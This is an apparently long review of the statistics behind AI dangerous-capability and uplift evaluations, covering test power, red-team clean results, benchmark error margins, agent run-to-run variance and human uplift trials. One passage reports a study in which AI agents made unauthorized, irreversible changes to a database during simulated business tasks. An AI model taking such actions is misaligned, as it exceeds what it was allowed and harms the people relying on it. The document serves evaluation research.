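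Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Their abstract does not name the evaluations. As a hypothetical example, a test with 20 attempts can't support a policy claim that implies a success rate below 5%, because even if all 20 fail, the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

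Sequential testing can reduce the number of attempts needed. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which compares a dangerous success rate with a rate low enough to count as absence. After each attempt, evaluators calculate how much more probable the results so far are under one rate than the other, and stop when the ratio is large enough in either direction.

Suppose the two rates are 10% and 2%. Each failure multiplies the ratio in favor of absence by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each success multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. Stopping when the ratio reaches 19 or 1/19 keeps both kinds of error to about 5%. A model that never succeeds passes after 35 attempts, and each success adds about 20 more. A fixed-length test needs 89 attempts to meet the same error limits, while the sequential test takes about 55 on average if the true rate is 2%. This 38% saving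 is close to the 40% maximum that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report for cases where the capability is absent.

Stopping a test early after a run of failures is reliable only if the attempts are independent. If evaluators repeat each task ten times before moving to the next, 35 straight failures cover only four tasks, and the test could stop before the model reaches a task it can do. Evaluators can avoid this by drawing a new task for each attempt.

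Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities, which creates more chances for error. If a model has five of them and each test has a 5% chance of missing the one it looks for, the chance of at least one miss is about 23% when the tests are independent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With five capabilities, each test is allowed only a 1% chance of a miss, and ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 459 failures instead of 299. The Simes correction is less strict when several results are strong. It uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of results at least as favorable to the capability being absent if the model were at the threshold. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 1%, the next with 2%, and so on up to 5%.

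A correction is necessary if the developer wants to claim separately that each capability is absent. It is unnecessary if the developer clears the model only when it passes all five tests, because a model with any one of the capabilities would still have to pass the test for that capability, and its chance of doing so is at most 5% even without a correction.

### What a clean result can prove

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, studies red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. A clean result means that none of the n prompts did so. Kaur asks how much it should change an evaluator's belief about two possibilities: that the model has a harm rate p, which is too high, or that its rate is acceptable, for instance half of p. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

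((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^n.

With 520 prompts and a p of 1%, this factor is 0.07. An evaluator who started with even odds would then put the chance of the higher rate at about 7%. With a p of 0.1%, the factor is 0.77, and the chance falls only from 50% to about 44%. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because both models would probably have produced one.

Kaur calculates how many independent prompts different claims require:

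| Claim after a clean result | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of the higher rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, then a test in which every attempt fails justifies release only if it lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of at least 100.

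Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" to mean the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds only if the higher harm rate is above about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for rarer harms and rely on other evidence. Kaur does not assert that any specific chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk is that rare, because the true rates are contested and mostly unmeasured. The 0.0014% threshold depends on the budget and the comparison. If the acceptable model never produced harmful output, a clean result would be about twice as informative, and the threshold would fall by half.

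Kaur's most surprising claim is that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. With 520 prompts, this is true for harm rates above 0.13%. When the test is used to tell a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence, measured in bits. But a model at 1% would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and a model at 0.5% between two and three, so a single harmful output is also evidence for the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges. The clean result outweighs evidence of danger only for harm rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%. A reproducible harmful output also proves that the model can produce it, and no number of clean results can refute that.

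### Better attempts instead of more attempts

More skilled testing can make a failed attempt stronger evidence that a model is acceptable. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the method would succeed against a dangerous model and how often against an acceptable one. In Kaur's illustration, an expert campaign draws harmful output from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 prompts that draw no harmful output at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded against an acceptable model 85% of the time, five failures would provide less evidence than that single one.

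This method requires a positive control, a model known to have the capability, on which evaluators can measure how often the procedure succeeds. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the procedure's success rate on them. Evaluators also need to count attempts carefully. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous response, has made one attempt. A second attempt means starting again with a different operator or random seed.

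### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur assessed the power of eight widely used safety test suites to detect that one model's harm rate was half another's. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100 questions. Two popular sets of harmful requests also had low power: 18.7% for HarmBench, with 400 prompts, and 22.6% for AdvBench, with 520. Reaching 80% power at these rates would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. If the rates were 8% and 4%, half of the suites had enough power.

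These figures are for comparing models, which takes far more prompts than putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate. If none of AdvBench's 520 prompts produces harmful output, the upper bound is 0.57%, although the suite has only 22.6% power for the comparison. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 1%. None has enough to rule out 0.1%, and a model with that rate would produce no harmful output on AdvBench 59% of the time.

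Kaur took only the size of each suite, and the harm rates are assumptions based on published estimates. The suites measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that check whether a model refuses too often, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The range from 15% to 59% therefore shows what tests of these sizes could detect, not how well each suite measures danger.

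The audit also assumes independent prompts, although Kaur notes that benchmarks often contain many variations on a few templates. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide only as much information as about 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Anthropic's test of Claude 2 illustrates the problem. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Readers cannot calculate the share of harmful responses, because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

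Even independent draws support conclusions only about the kind of prompt or task that evaluators sampled. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that random sampling can establish a model's average performance on a fixed distribution of tasks, whatever the model's internal structure. They also prove that finite testing generally can't establish claims about every task in a large family unless evaluators know something about how the model works, because the model can behave differently on a small set of untested tasks. For example, a model that fails 299 random hacking tasks could still succeed reliably against one rare type of software.

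### From harmful outputs to capabilities

Kaur's formulas apply to any event that evaluators can count, including successes at a dangerous task. The audit's results apply less directly, because a model can pass a red-team test by refusing, even if it has all the knowledge needed to cause harm. Evaluators learn about the model's safeguards from such a result, but little about what the model could do for someone who removed them.

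The number of failures needed also depends on the success rate that defines the threshold. If a capability threshold corresponds to solving half of all tasks, a handful of failures is enough to rule the capability out, and Kaur's concern about very rare events doesn't apply. The UK AI Security Institute considers failed capability tests a good basis for arguing that a weak system is safe, provided developers also explain why the tests were sufficient. It adds that confidence in this argument should decrease as results approach the danger threshold.

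Low success rates matter when an attacker can try many times and recognize a success. A model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. To show that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is below 10%, evaluators would have to rule out a rate of about 0.1% per attempt, which takes 2,844 independent failures.

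## How precise are scores from benchmarks of a few hundred items or fewer?

When a model solves some items and fails others, the precision of its score depends mainly on the number of items. At a score of 50%, the 95% interval extends about 15 percentage points either way on a 40-task benchmark and about 5 points on a 322-question benchmark. Developers use benchmarks of both sizes to test for dangerous capabilities.

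### Margins of error for real benchmarks

*Cybench* (2024) contains 40 hacking challenges from professional-level competitions. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. A second version, released in July 2026, has 279 questions, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The other sizes in the table come from Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a small open-weight coding model.

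The margins are 1.96 standard errors at a score of 50%, where the interval is widest. They assume that items are independent and that each is attempted once.

| Benchmark | Items | 95% margin at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 1,273 | ±2.7 points |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | ±5.5 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, second version | 279 | ±5.9 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text-only questions | 101 | ±9.8 |
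| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 100 | ±9.8 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | 82 | ±10.8 |
| Cybench | 40 | ±15.5 |
| Meta's native code exploitation test | 12 | ±28 |
| Hack The Box machines | 10 | ±31 |

A subset of a benchmark gives less precise scores than the full benchmark. Meta left out the virology questions with images, which cut the test to 101 questions and nearly doubled the margin of error. Reflection AI reports that five leading models scored within one point of each other on the 100-question pathogens test, which is far too small a gap to rank them.

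On Cybench, Meta gave Code World Model ten attempts at each task and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 10 of 40 tasks, or 25%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 40%. The result would be inconclusive for any danger threshold in that range.

Meta also breaks the results down by difficulty, and its percentages imply 14 easy, 18 medium and 8 hard tasks. Code World Model solved one of the eight hard tasks, which gives an interval of 2% to 47% for its success rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the best overall score, 11 of 40, but solved no hard tasks. Meta suggests that the difficulty labels may not match what is hard for AI, and that the model sometimes described an attack without carrying it out. Chance could also explain the result, because a model with a true success rate of 12.5% would fail all eight hard tasks about a third of the time.

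Meta concluded that Code World Model performs at or below the level of other open models. Cybench alone is weak evidence for this. If the two models' results are independent, the interval for the difference between their scores runs from Code World Model scoring 22 points below gpt-oss-120b to 17 points above it. Meta's conclusion has stronger support because it also draws on more than a dozen other tests.

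### More attempts or more questions?

Current proposals for error bars draw heavily on the methods that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a much larger population of possible questions. The model's score on question i is then

s_i = x_i + ε_i,

where x_i is its average score over endless attempts at that question and ε_i is the luck of the attempt. With K attempts at each of n questions, the variance of the overall score is

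(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n.

Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, and E[σ²] measures how much its answers to the same question vary. More attempts per question reduce only E[σ²]'s contribution to the variance of the score, while more questions reduce both contributions.

Suppose the model's success rates on the questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The variance between questions, Var(x), is then 1/12, and the average variance between attempts at the same question, E[σ²], is 1/6. Miller calculates that two attempts per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. On a 40-task benchmark, four attempts per task would narrow the margin of error from 15.5 points to 11, and unlimited attempts would narrow it to 9, the same as one attempt at each of 120 tasks.

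Meta's results show the same limit. Code World Model answered each of the pathogens test's 100 questions seven times and scored 31.2%, with a margin of error of 7.8 points. One attempt per question would have given a margin of about 9 points, while 700 different questions answered once would have given about 3.4. Meta calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling both the questions and the answers to each question, so they include the uncertainty from both.

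Repeated attempts improve precision even less when evaluators count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Ten attempts at each of Cybench's 40 tasks then produce only 40 yes-or-no results, and the margin of error depends on those 40. The extra attempts change what the test measures, from success on one try to success within ten. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) instead averages three runs of a 39-challenge version of Cybench, which reduces the effect of luck in individual runs.

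For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, evaluators can remove this luck entirely by using the probability the model assigns to the correct answer as its score. Miller warns against trying to reduce the luck by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. If a model's success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a temperature of zero turns every rate above 50% into 100% and every rate below 50% into 0%. The variance between questions then triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more attempts at each question can't reduce it.

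All these intervals assume that the questions are a random sample, which is often untrue. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% had any items chosen by random sampling.

### Questions that share a source

Benchmarks often contain several questions about the same text, organism or piece of software, which provide less information than unrelated questions. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this:

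SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ(s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)).

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group, and s̄ is the average score. The sum is larger when a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong. On results from Anthropic's models, accounting for this clustering tripled the standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and raised it by 88% for a set of 250 math problems in ten languages.

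Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew tests of 100 math problems from a larger pool. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. With the ten-template tests, ordinary 95% intervals contained the score for the whole pool only 51% of the time.

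Resampling whole templates, a method similar to clustered standard errors, raised coverage to 85%. Ten templates are too few to show reliably how much templates differ. Qiu raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated tests by estimating the correlation from separate questions and widening the intervals accordingly.

The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks from 12 code repositories. Forty tasks from two repositories gave a score about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random would. Results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict this loss of precision for a typical new one, so developers with records of past tests could make the same correction with little extra work.

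One of Meta's biological tests has 400 questions based on 60 protocols for 15 organisms. The 4.7-point margin reported for Code World Model comes from resampling the questions individually. If results for the same organism had a correlation of just 0.1, the margin would be about 9 points.

### Comparing two models

The simplest way to compare a new model with an older one is to treat the two scores as independent, which gives the difference a standard error of √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If both models answered the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting their scores on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences. Questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so subtracting removes much of the random variation that comes from which questions the test includes. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5 and equal standard errors, the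 standard error of the difference is 29% smaller than if the scores are treated as independent.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions such a comparison needs:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect, and ω² measures how much the gap between the models' true success rates varies from question to question. The σ² terms are the variances of each model's repeated answers, and the K terms are the numbers of attempts. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84.

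Suppose a developer wants to detect a difference of 10 points with one attempt per question. If each model's success rates are spread evenly and the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5, ω² is 1/12 and both σ² terms are 1/6. The formula gives

n = 7.85 × (1/12 + 1/6 + 1/6)/0.1² ≈ 327,

almost exactly the size of the full Virology Capabilities Test. The next table shows the smallest differences that other tests could detect under the same assumptions.

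| Questions | One attempt each | Ten attempts each | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 29 points | 15 points | 13 points |
| 101 | 18 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| 322 | 10 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

A test with 40 tasks and one attempt at each would miss even a 20-point improvement about half the time. Under the must-demonstrate rule, the older model's clearance would then apply to the new model.

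In one example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions if the answers have no randomness, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The example mistakenly sets ω² at 1/9, but its stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 727 questions. Few specialized dangerous-capability benchmarks come close to even that lower number.

### Which interval to use on a small test

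Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that specialized benchmarks are often too small for this approximation. They simulated 80,000 test results from models with known success rates, using between 3 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the data, were also too narrow.

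The normal approximation is worst near 0% and 100%, because it estimates the standard error from the observed score. When the true rate is low, a model that does badly by chance gets too low a score and too small a margin of error. If a model's true success rate on a 20-task test is 10%, the normal interval misses that rate about 12% of the time, nearly always because the model solves no tasks and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. This error favors the developer under the must-rule-out rule.

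Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternative intervals for a single score. The Wilson interval contains every success rate statistically compatible with the result, with the standard error calculated at that rate instead of at the observed score. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely, and updates it with the data. After S successes in N tasks, the true rate has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. The two intervals are usually similar on small tests.

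The exact (Clopper-Pearson) method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too conservative because its intervals are usually wider than necessary. The table shows intervals from three methods for the Cybench results.

| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 40 tasks | 12% to 38% | 14% to 40% | 13% to 41% |
| 1 of 8 hard tasks | −10% to 35% | 2% to 47% | 0.3% to 53% |
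| 0 of 8 hard tasks | 0% to 0% | 0% to 32% | 0% to 37% |

Wilson intervals are a good choice for reporting scores, but the exact method is safer for concluding that a model is below a danger threshold. If a model fails all 20 attempts, the one-sided Wilson upper bound on its success rate is 11.9%, and the exact bound is 13.9%. Suppose the threshold were 12.5%. A model with a true success rate of 12.5% would fail all 20 attempts, and so be cleared under the Wilson method, 6.9% of the time, which is more than the permitted 5%.

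In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small tests with grouped questions, even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every size. A Bayesian method also worked best for comparing two AI models on the same questions. These methods assume a prior, but Bowyer and colleagues found that they generally did no worse than the normal approximation even when the prior was wrong.

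### How much agents vary between runs

Chance can greatly change an agent's result on a single attempt, because one early choice can affect everything that follows. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each agent went through all 500 tasks ten times under identical conditions, and the gap between its highest and lowest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In one example, two runs had identical reasoning for the first 93 tokens, or word fragments. The agent then searched a single file and failed in one run, but searched a whole directory and fixed the bug in the other.

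The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. On a test with only 40 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be about 5 points, not counting the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

Repeated runs also show what an attacker could achieve by retrying. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34% of tasks on an average attempt but solved 53% at least once in five attempts.

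Run-to-run variation matters most when a test has very few tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and collected 584 runs. When they compared two agent-model pairings using three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling them apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

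An agent's overall score can be stable across runs even when its results on individual tasks are not. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of a coding agent in which 16 of 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. These differences largely canceled out, and the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points on a 100-point scale. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents' overall scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points across three rounds, while their scores on individual tasks typically varied by 7 to 13 points. The ranking of the agents changed little. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the configurations tested completed their task in some runs but not in others.

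A single run is especially unreliable for finding rare failures. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested nine models on simulated business tasks and recorded when they made unauthorized, irreversible changes to a database. No task led to damage on every run. The most capable model caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run of the task would miss the problem 84% of the time, and ten runs would miss it about 18% of the time.

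Some newer agents are much more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It got full credit every time on 42 tasks, never on six, and sometimes on the other two. The 95% interval for the share of similar tasks it could solve every time still runs from 71% to 92%. Narrowing it would require more tasks, because more runs of the same 50 would add little information.

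### How often evaluations report uncertainty

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that natural language processing researchers often used tests too small to detect the improvements they claimed. One popular test had 147 items and could reliably detect only gains above about 5 points, while the average claimed gain was 1.7 points.

Many papers still do not report how uncertain their results are. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) audited papers from 2024 to 2026 that used an AI model to judge which system performed better. About 46% of the eligible papers reported uncertainty, and about 20% reported replication. An AI model coded the papers, and its answers matched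 human checks about 88% of the time. The two surveys cover different kinds of research, so the higher figure does not show that practice has improved.

Neither survey focused on developers' dangerous-capability reports, which can give intervals for some tests but not others. Meta gives 95% intervals for its biological and chemical tests, most of which have at least 100 questions, but none for its three tests of practical hacking, which have 40, 12 and 10 items.

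## What effects have trials with human participants been large enough to detect?

Published uplift trials have had between 10 and 153 participants, whereas a benchmark can have hundreds of items. Most of these trials could detect only large effects, so their negative results do not rule out effects that would matter.

### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that tested whether GPT-4 helped people find information about making biological threats. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each cohort, 25 people had GPT-4 and the internet, and 25 had only the internet. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that answered dangerous questions without refusing.

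Participants completed five written tasks, and graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students, while completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. After correcting for multiple comparisons, OpenAI found none of the differences statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift".

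A non-significant result does not establish the upper limit that "at most" implies. If the experts' average accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points within each group, the 95% interval for their gain would run from almost nothing to about 1.7 points, twice the observed gain.

OpenAI acknowledged that its sample allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected". It had limited the number of participants because of cost, time and the danger of teaching more people about biological threats. It also noted that most statistical methods aim to limit false positives, although false negatives may be much more harmful in tests of model risk.

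### What 25 people per group can detect

For a comparison of two averages with n people in each group, the minimum detectable effect is approximately

(z_α + z_β) × √(2/n)

standard deviations. With a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the z values are 1.645 and 0.842, so 25 people per group gives 2.487 × √(2/25), or about 0.7 standard deviations. An effect of that size would lift the average participant above about 76% of the people working without the model. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, the trial would miss it about 45% of the time.

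An evaluator who considers false negatives worse than false positives can accept more false positives. Allowing a 20% false-positive rate instead of 5% would lower the minimum detectable effect from 0.7 to about 0.48 standard deviations with the same number of participants.

In its GPT-4 trial, OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test for each combination of five metrics (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time and self-rated difficulty), five tasks and two cohorts, then applied the Bonferroni correction to the 50 tests. Without a correction, 50 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 92% of the time even if GPT-4 had no effect. The correction greatly reduces that chance, but it also makes real effects much harder to detect.

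| Tests corrected for | Permitted error per test | Minimum detectable effect | Power to detect 0.7 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.70 | 80% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.90 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.97 | 46% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1.11 | 27% |

OpenAI did not say how many tests it corrected for, so the last row is an estimate of how strict its standard was. Under the must-demonstrate rule, a correction like this favors the developer, and each additional metric makes a crossing harder to demonstrate.

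### The dispute over the correction

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so made no correction. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, centered his criticism on this footnote. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one works. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and Marcus thought a single test of it needed no correction. In his view, OpenAI had underreported a risk, probably by accident.

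A single test of overall accuracy is also much more sensitive than 50 separate tests on the same data. Suppose that GPT-4 helps equally on all five tasks, and that a person's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the five scores removes some of the noise, and the minimum detectable effect falls to 0.54 of a single task's standard deviation, from 1.11 with 50 separate tests.

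The case for some correction is that OpenAI reported five metrics for two cohorts and did not name one as the main outcome. If OpenAI could have picked the best of those ten results afterward, and the results were independent, there would have been a 40% chance of at least one significant result by luck alone. Accuracy is the natural choice of main outcome, so the real risk of a false positive was probably much lower. But nobody can establish after the fact that OpenAI would have chosen accuracy whatever the results. Marcus himself called for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test, one the researchers commit to publicly before they see the data.

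Marcus also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. However, the same 50 people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include more capable biologists, it would tend to do better on every task. With a correlation of 0.5 between tasks, the probability that the GPT-4 group would do better on all five by luck is 1 in 6.

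Another weakness was the scoring, as Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. If GPT-4 helped mainly with later steps, this scoring would have hidden some of its effect.

### Four experts against one

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, a level it treated as a possible cause for concern. On one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Marcus described the experts with GPT-4 as four times more likely to succeed.

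The numbers are too small to support that ratio. If GPT-4 made no difference, and five of the 50 experts were going to reach the mark anyway, the probability that at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group is

(C(25,4) × 25 + C(25,5)) / C(50,5) ≈ 0.17,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. This is the one-sided Fisher exact test, and its result is well above the usual 5% cut-off. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.5 to 33. Marcus also singled out this task from five, which is the kind of selection that corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to address.

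But the test had little chance of detecting an increase that large, even if it was real. If GPT-4 raised the share of experts reaching the mark from 4% to 16%, a trial with 25 people per group would produce a significant result on Fisher's exact test only about 22% of the time. An 80% chance of detection would require at least 76 people per group.

Reducing scores to pass or fail also discards information, as Marcus noted. If scores are roughly normally distributed and only about 10% of people pass, comparing pass rates retains about a third of the information in the scores, so the 25 people provide about as much information as 9 would in a comparison of average scores. The pass rate may still be more relevant, because a plan that scores 5 out of 10 may be no more dangerous than one that scores 3.

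### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest uplift trial so far in a physical laboratory, the 153-person trial mentioned at the start. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five harmless tasks that together model a more worrying process.

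The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each result came from. The researchers had also preregistered one main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, which avoided a dispute like the one over OpenAI's footnote.

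Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result does not rule out that AI cut the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

The result looks more informative as a difference than as a ratio. The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The trial ruled out a gain of 10 points but not a doubling. Whether it supports a claim of safety depends on whether the capability threshold refers to a difference or a ratio, and a threshold worded as "significantly help" does not specify which.

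Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. This accurately describes the trial's results. As a claim about the models' true effect, it holds for the difference in completion rates but is too strong for their ratio.

### How low completion rates reduced the trial's power

Hong and colleagues expected, based on pilot simulations, that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With a one-sided 5% test, about 75 people per group would give 90% power to detect that difference, so the trial was large enough if those estimates were right.

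Most of the shortfall came from two of the core tasks. The researchers had assumed that 58.5% and 42% of the internet group would succeed at them, but only about 18% and 12% did. They had also expected roughly 45 people across both groups to complete the whole sequence, but nine did.

When few people succeed, precision depends mainly on the number of successes. If a people in one group of n₁ and b people in another group of n₂ succeed, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is approximately

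√(1/a + 1/b − 1/n₁ − 1/n₂).

At the planned rates, about 31 people in one group and 14 in the other would have finished. The standard error of the log ratio would have been 0.28, so the 95% interval would have run from the estimated ratio divided by 1.7 to the estimated ratio multiplied by 1.7. With only four and five completions, the standard error was 0.65 and the factor was 3.6. The 144 people who did not finish added very little to the precision of the ratio.

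Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using the internet group's actual completion rate. The trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which would mean a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 12.4%. It had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would mean a rise to 17.5%.

Power fell from 90% to 36% for two reasons. First, the 90% was for detecting a larger effect, equivalent to an odds ratio of 2.9 rather than 2. Power to detect an odds ratio of 2 would have been only about 57% even if 18.8% of the internet group had finished. Second, the low completion rate reduced power from about 57% to 36%.

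The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect if AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 20%, a threefold increase. Five people in the internet group finished, so at least 13 in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant. If nobody in the internet group had finished, five in the AI group would have been enough.

The next table shows how many people a trial needs to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubles the completion rate.

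| Completion rate without AI | With AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 18 |
| 18.8% | 37.6% | 70 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 250 |
| 2% | 4% | 900 |

This is a problem for any trial of a realistic threat, because the most dangerous tasks tend to be ones that few novices can complete. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to estimate completion rates, or longer trials that give more people time to finish.

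### Results on single tasks

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest on the core task that most people completed, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (one-sided p = 0.059). The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 19 points on this task, more than the 13.6 points observed.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 64 in each group, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable because AI could have influenced who kept attending. The equal numbers are reassuring, but the regular attenders in one group may still have differed from those in the other.

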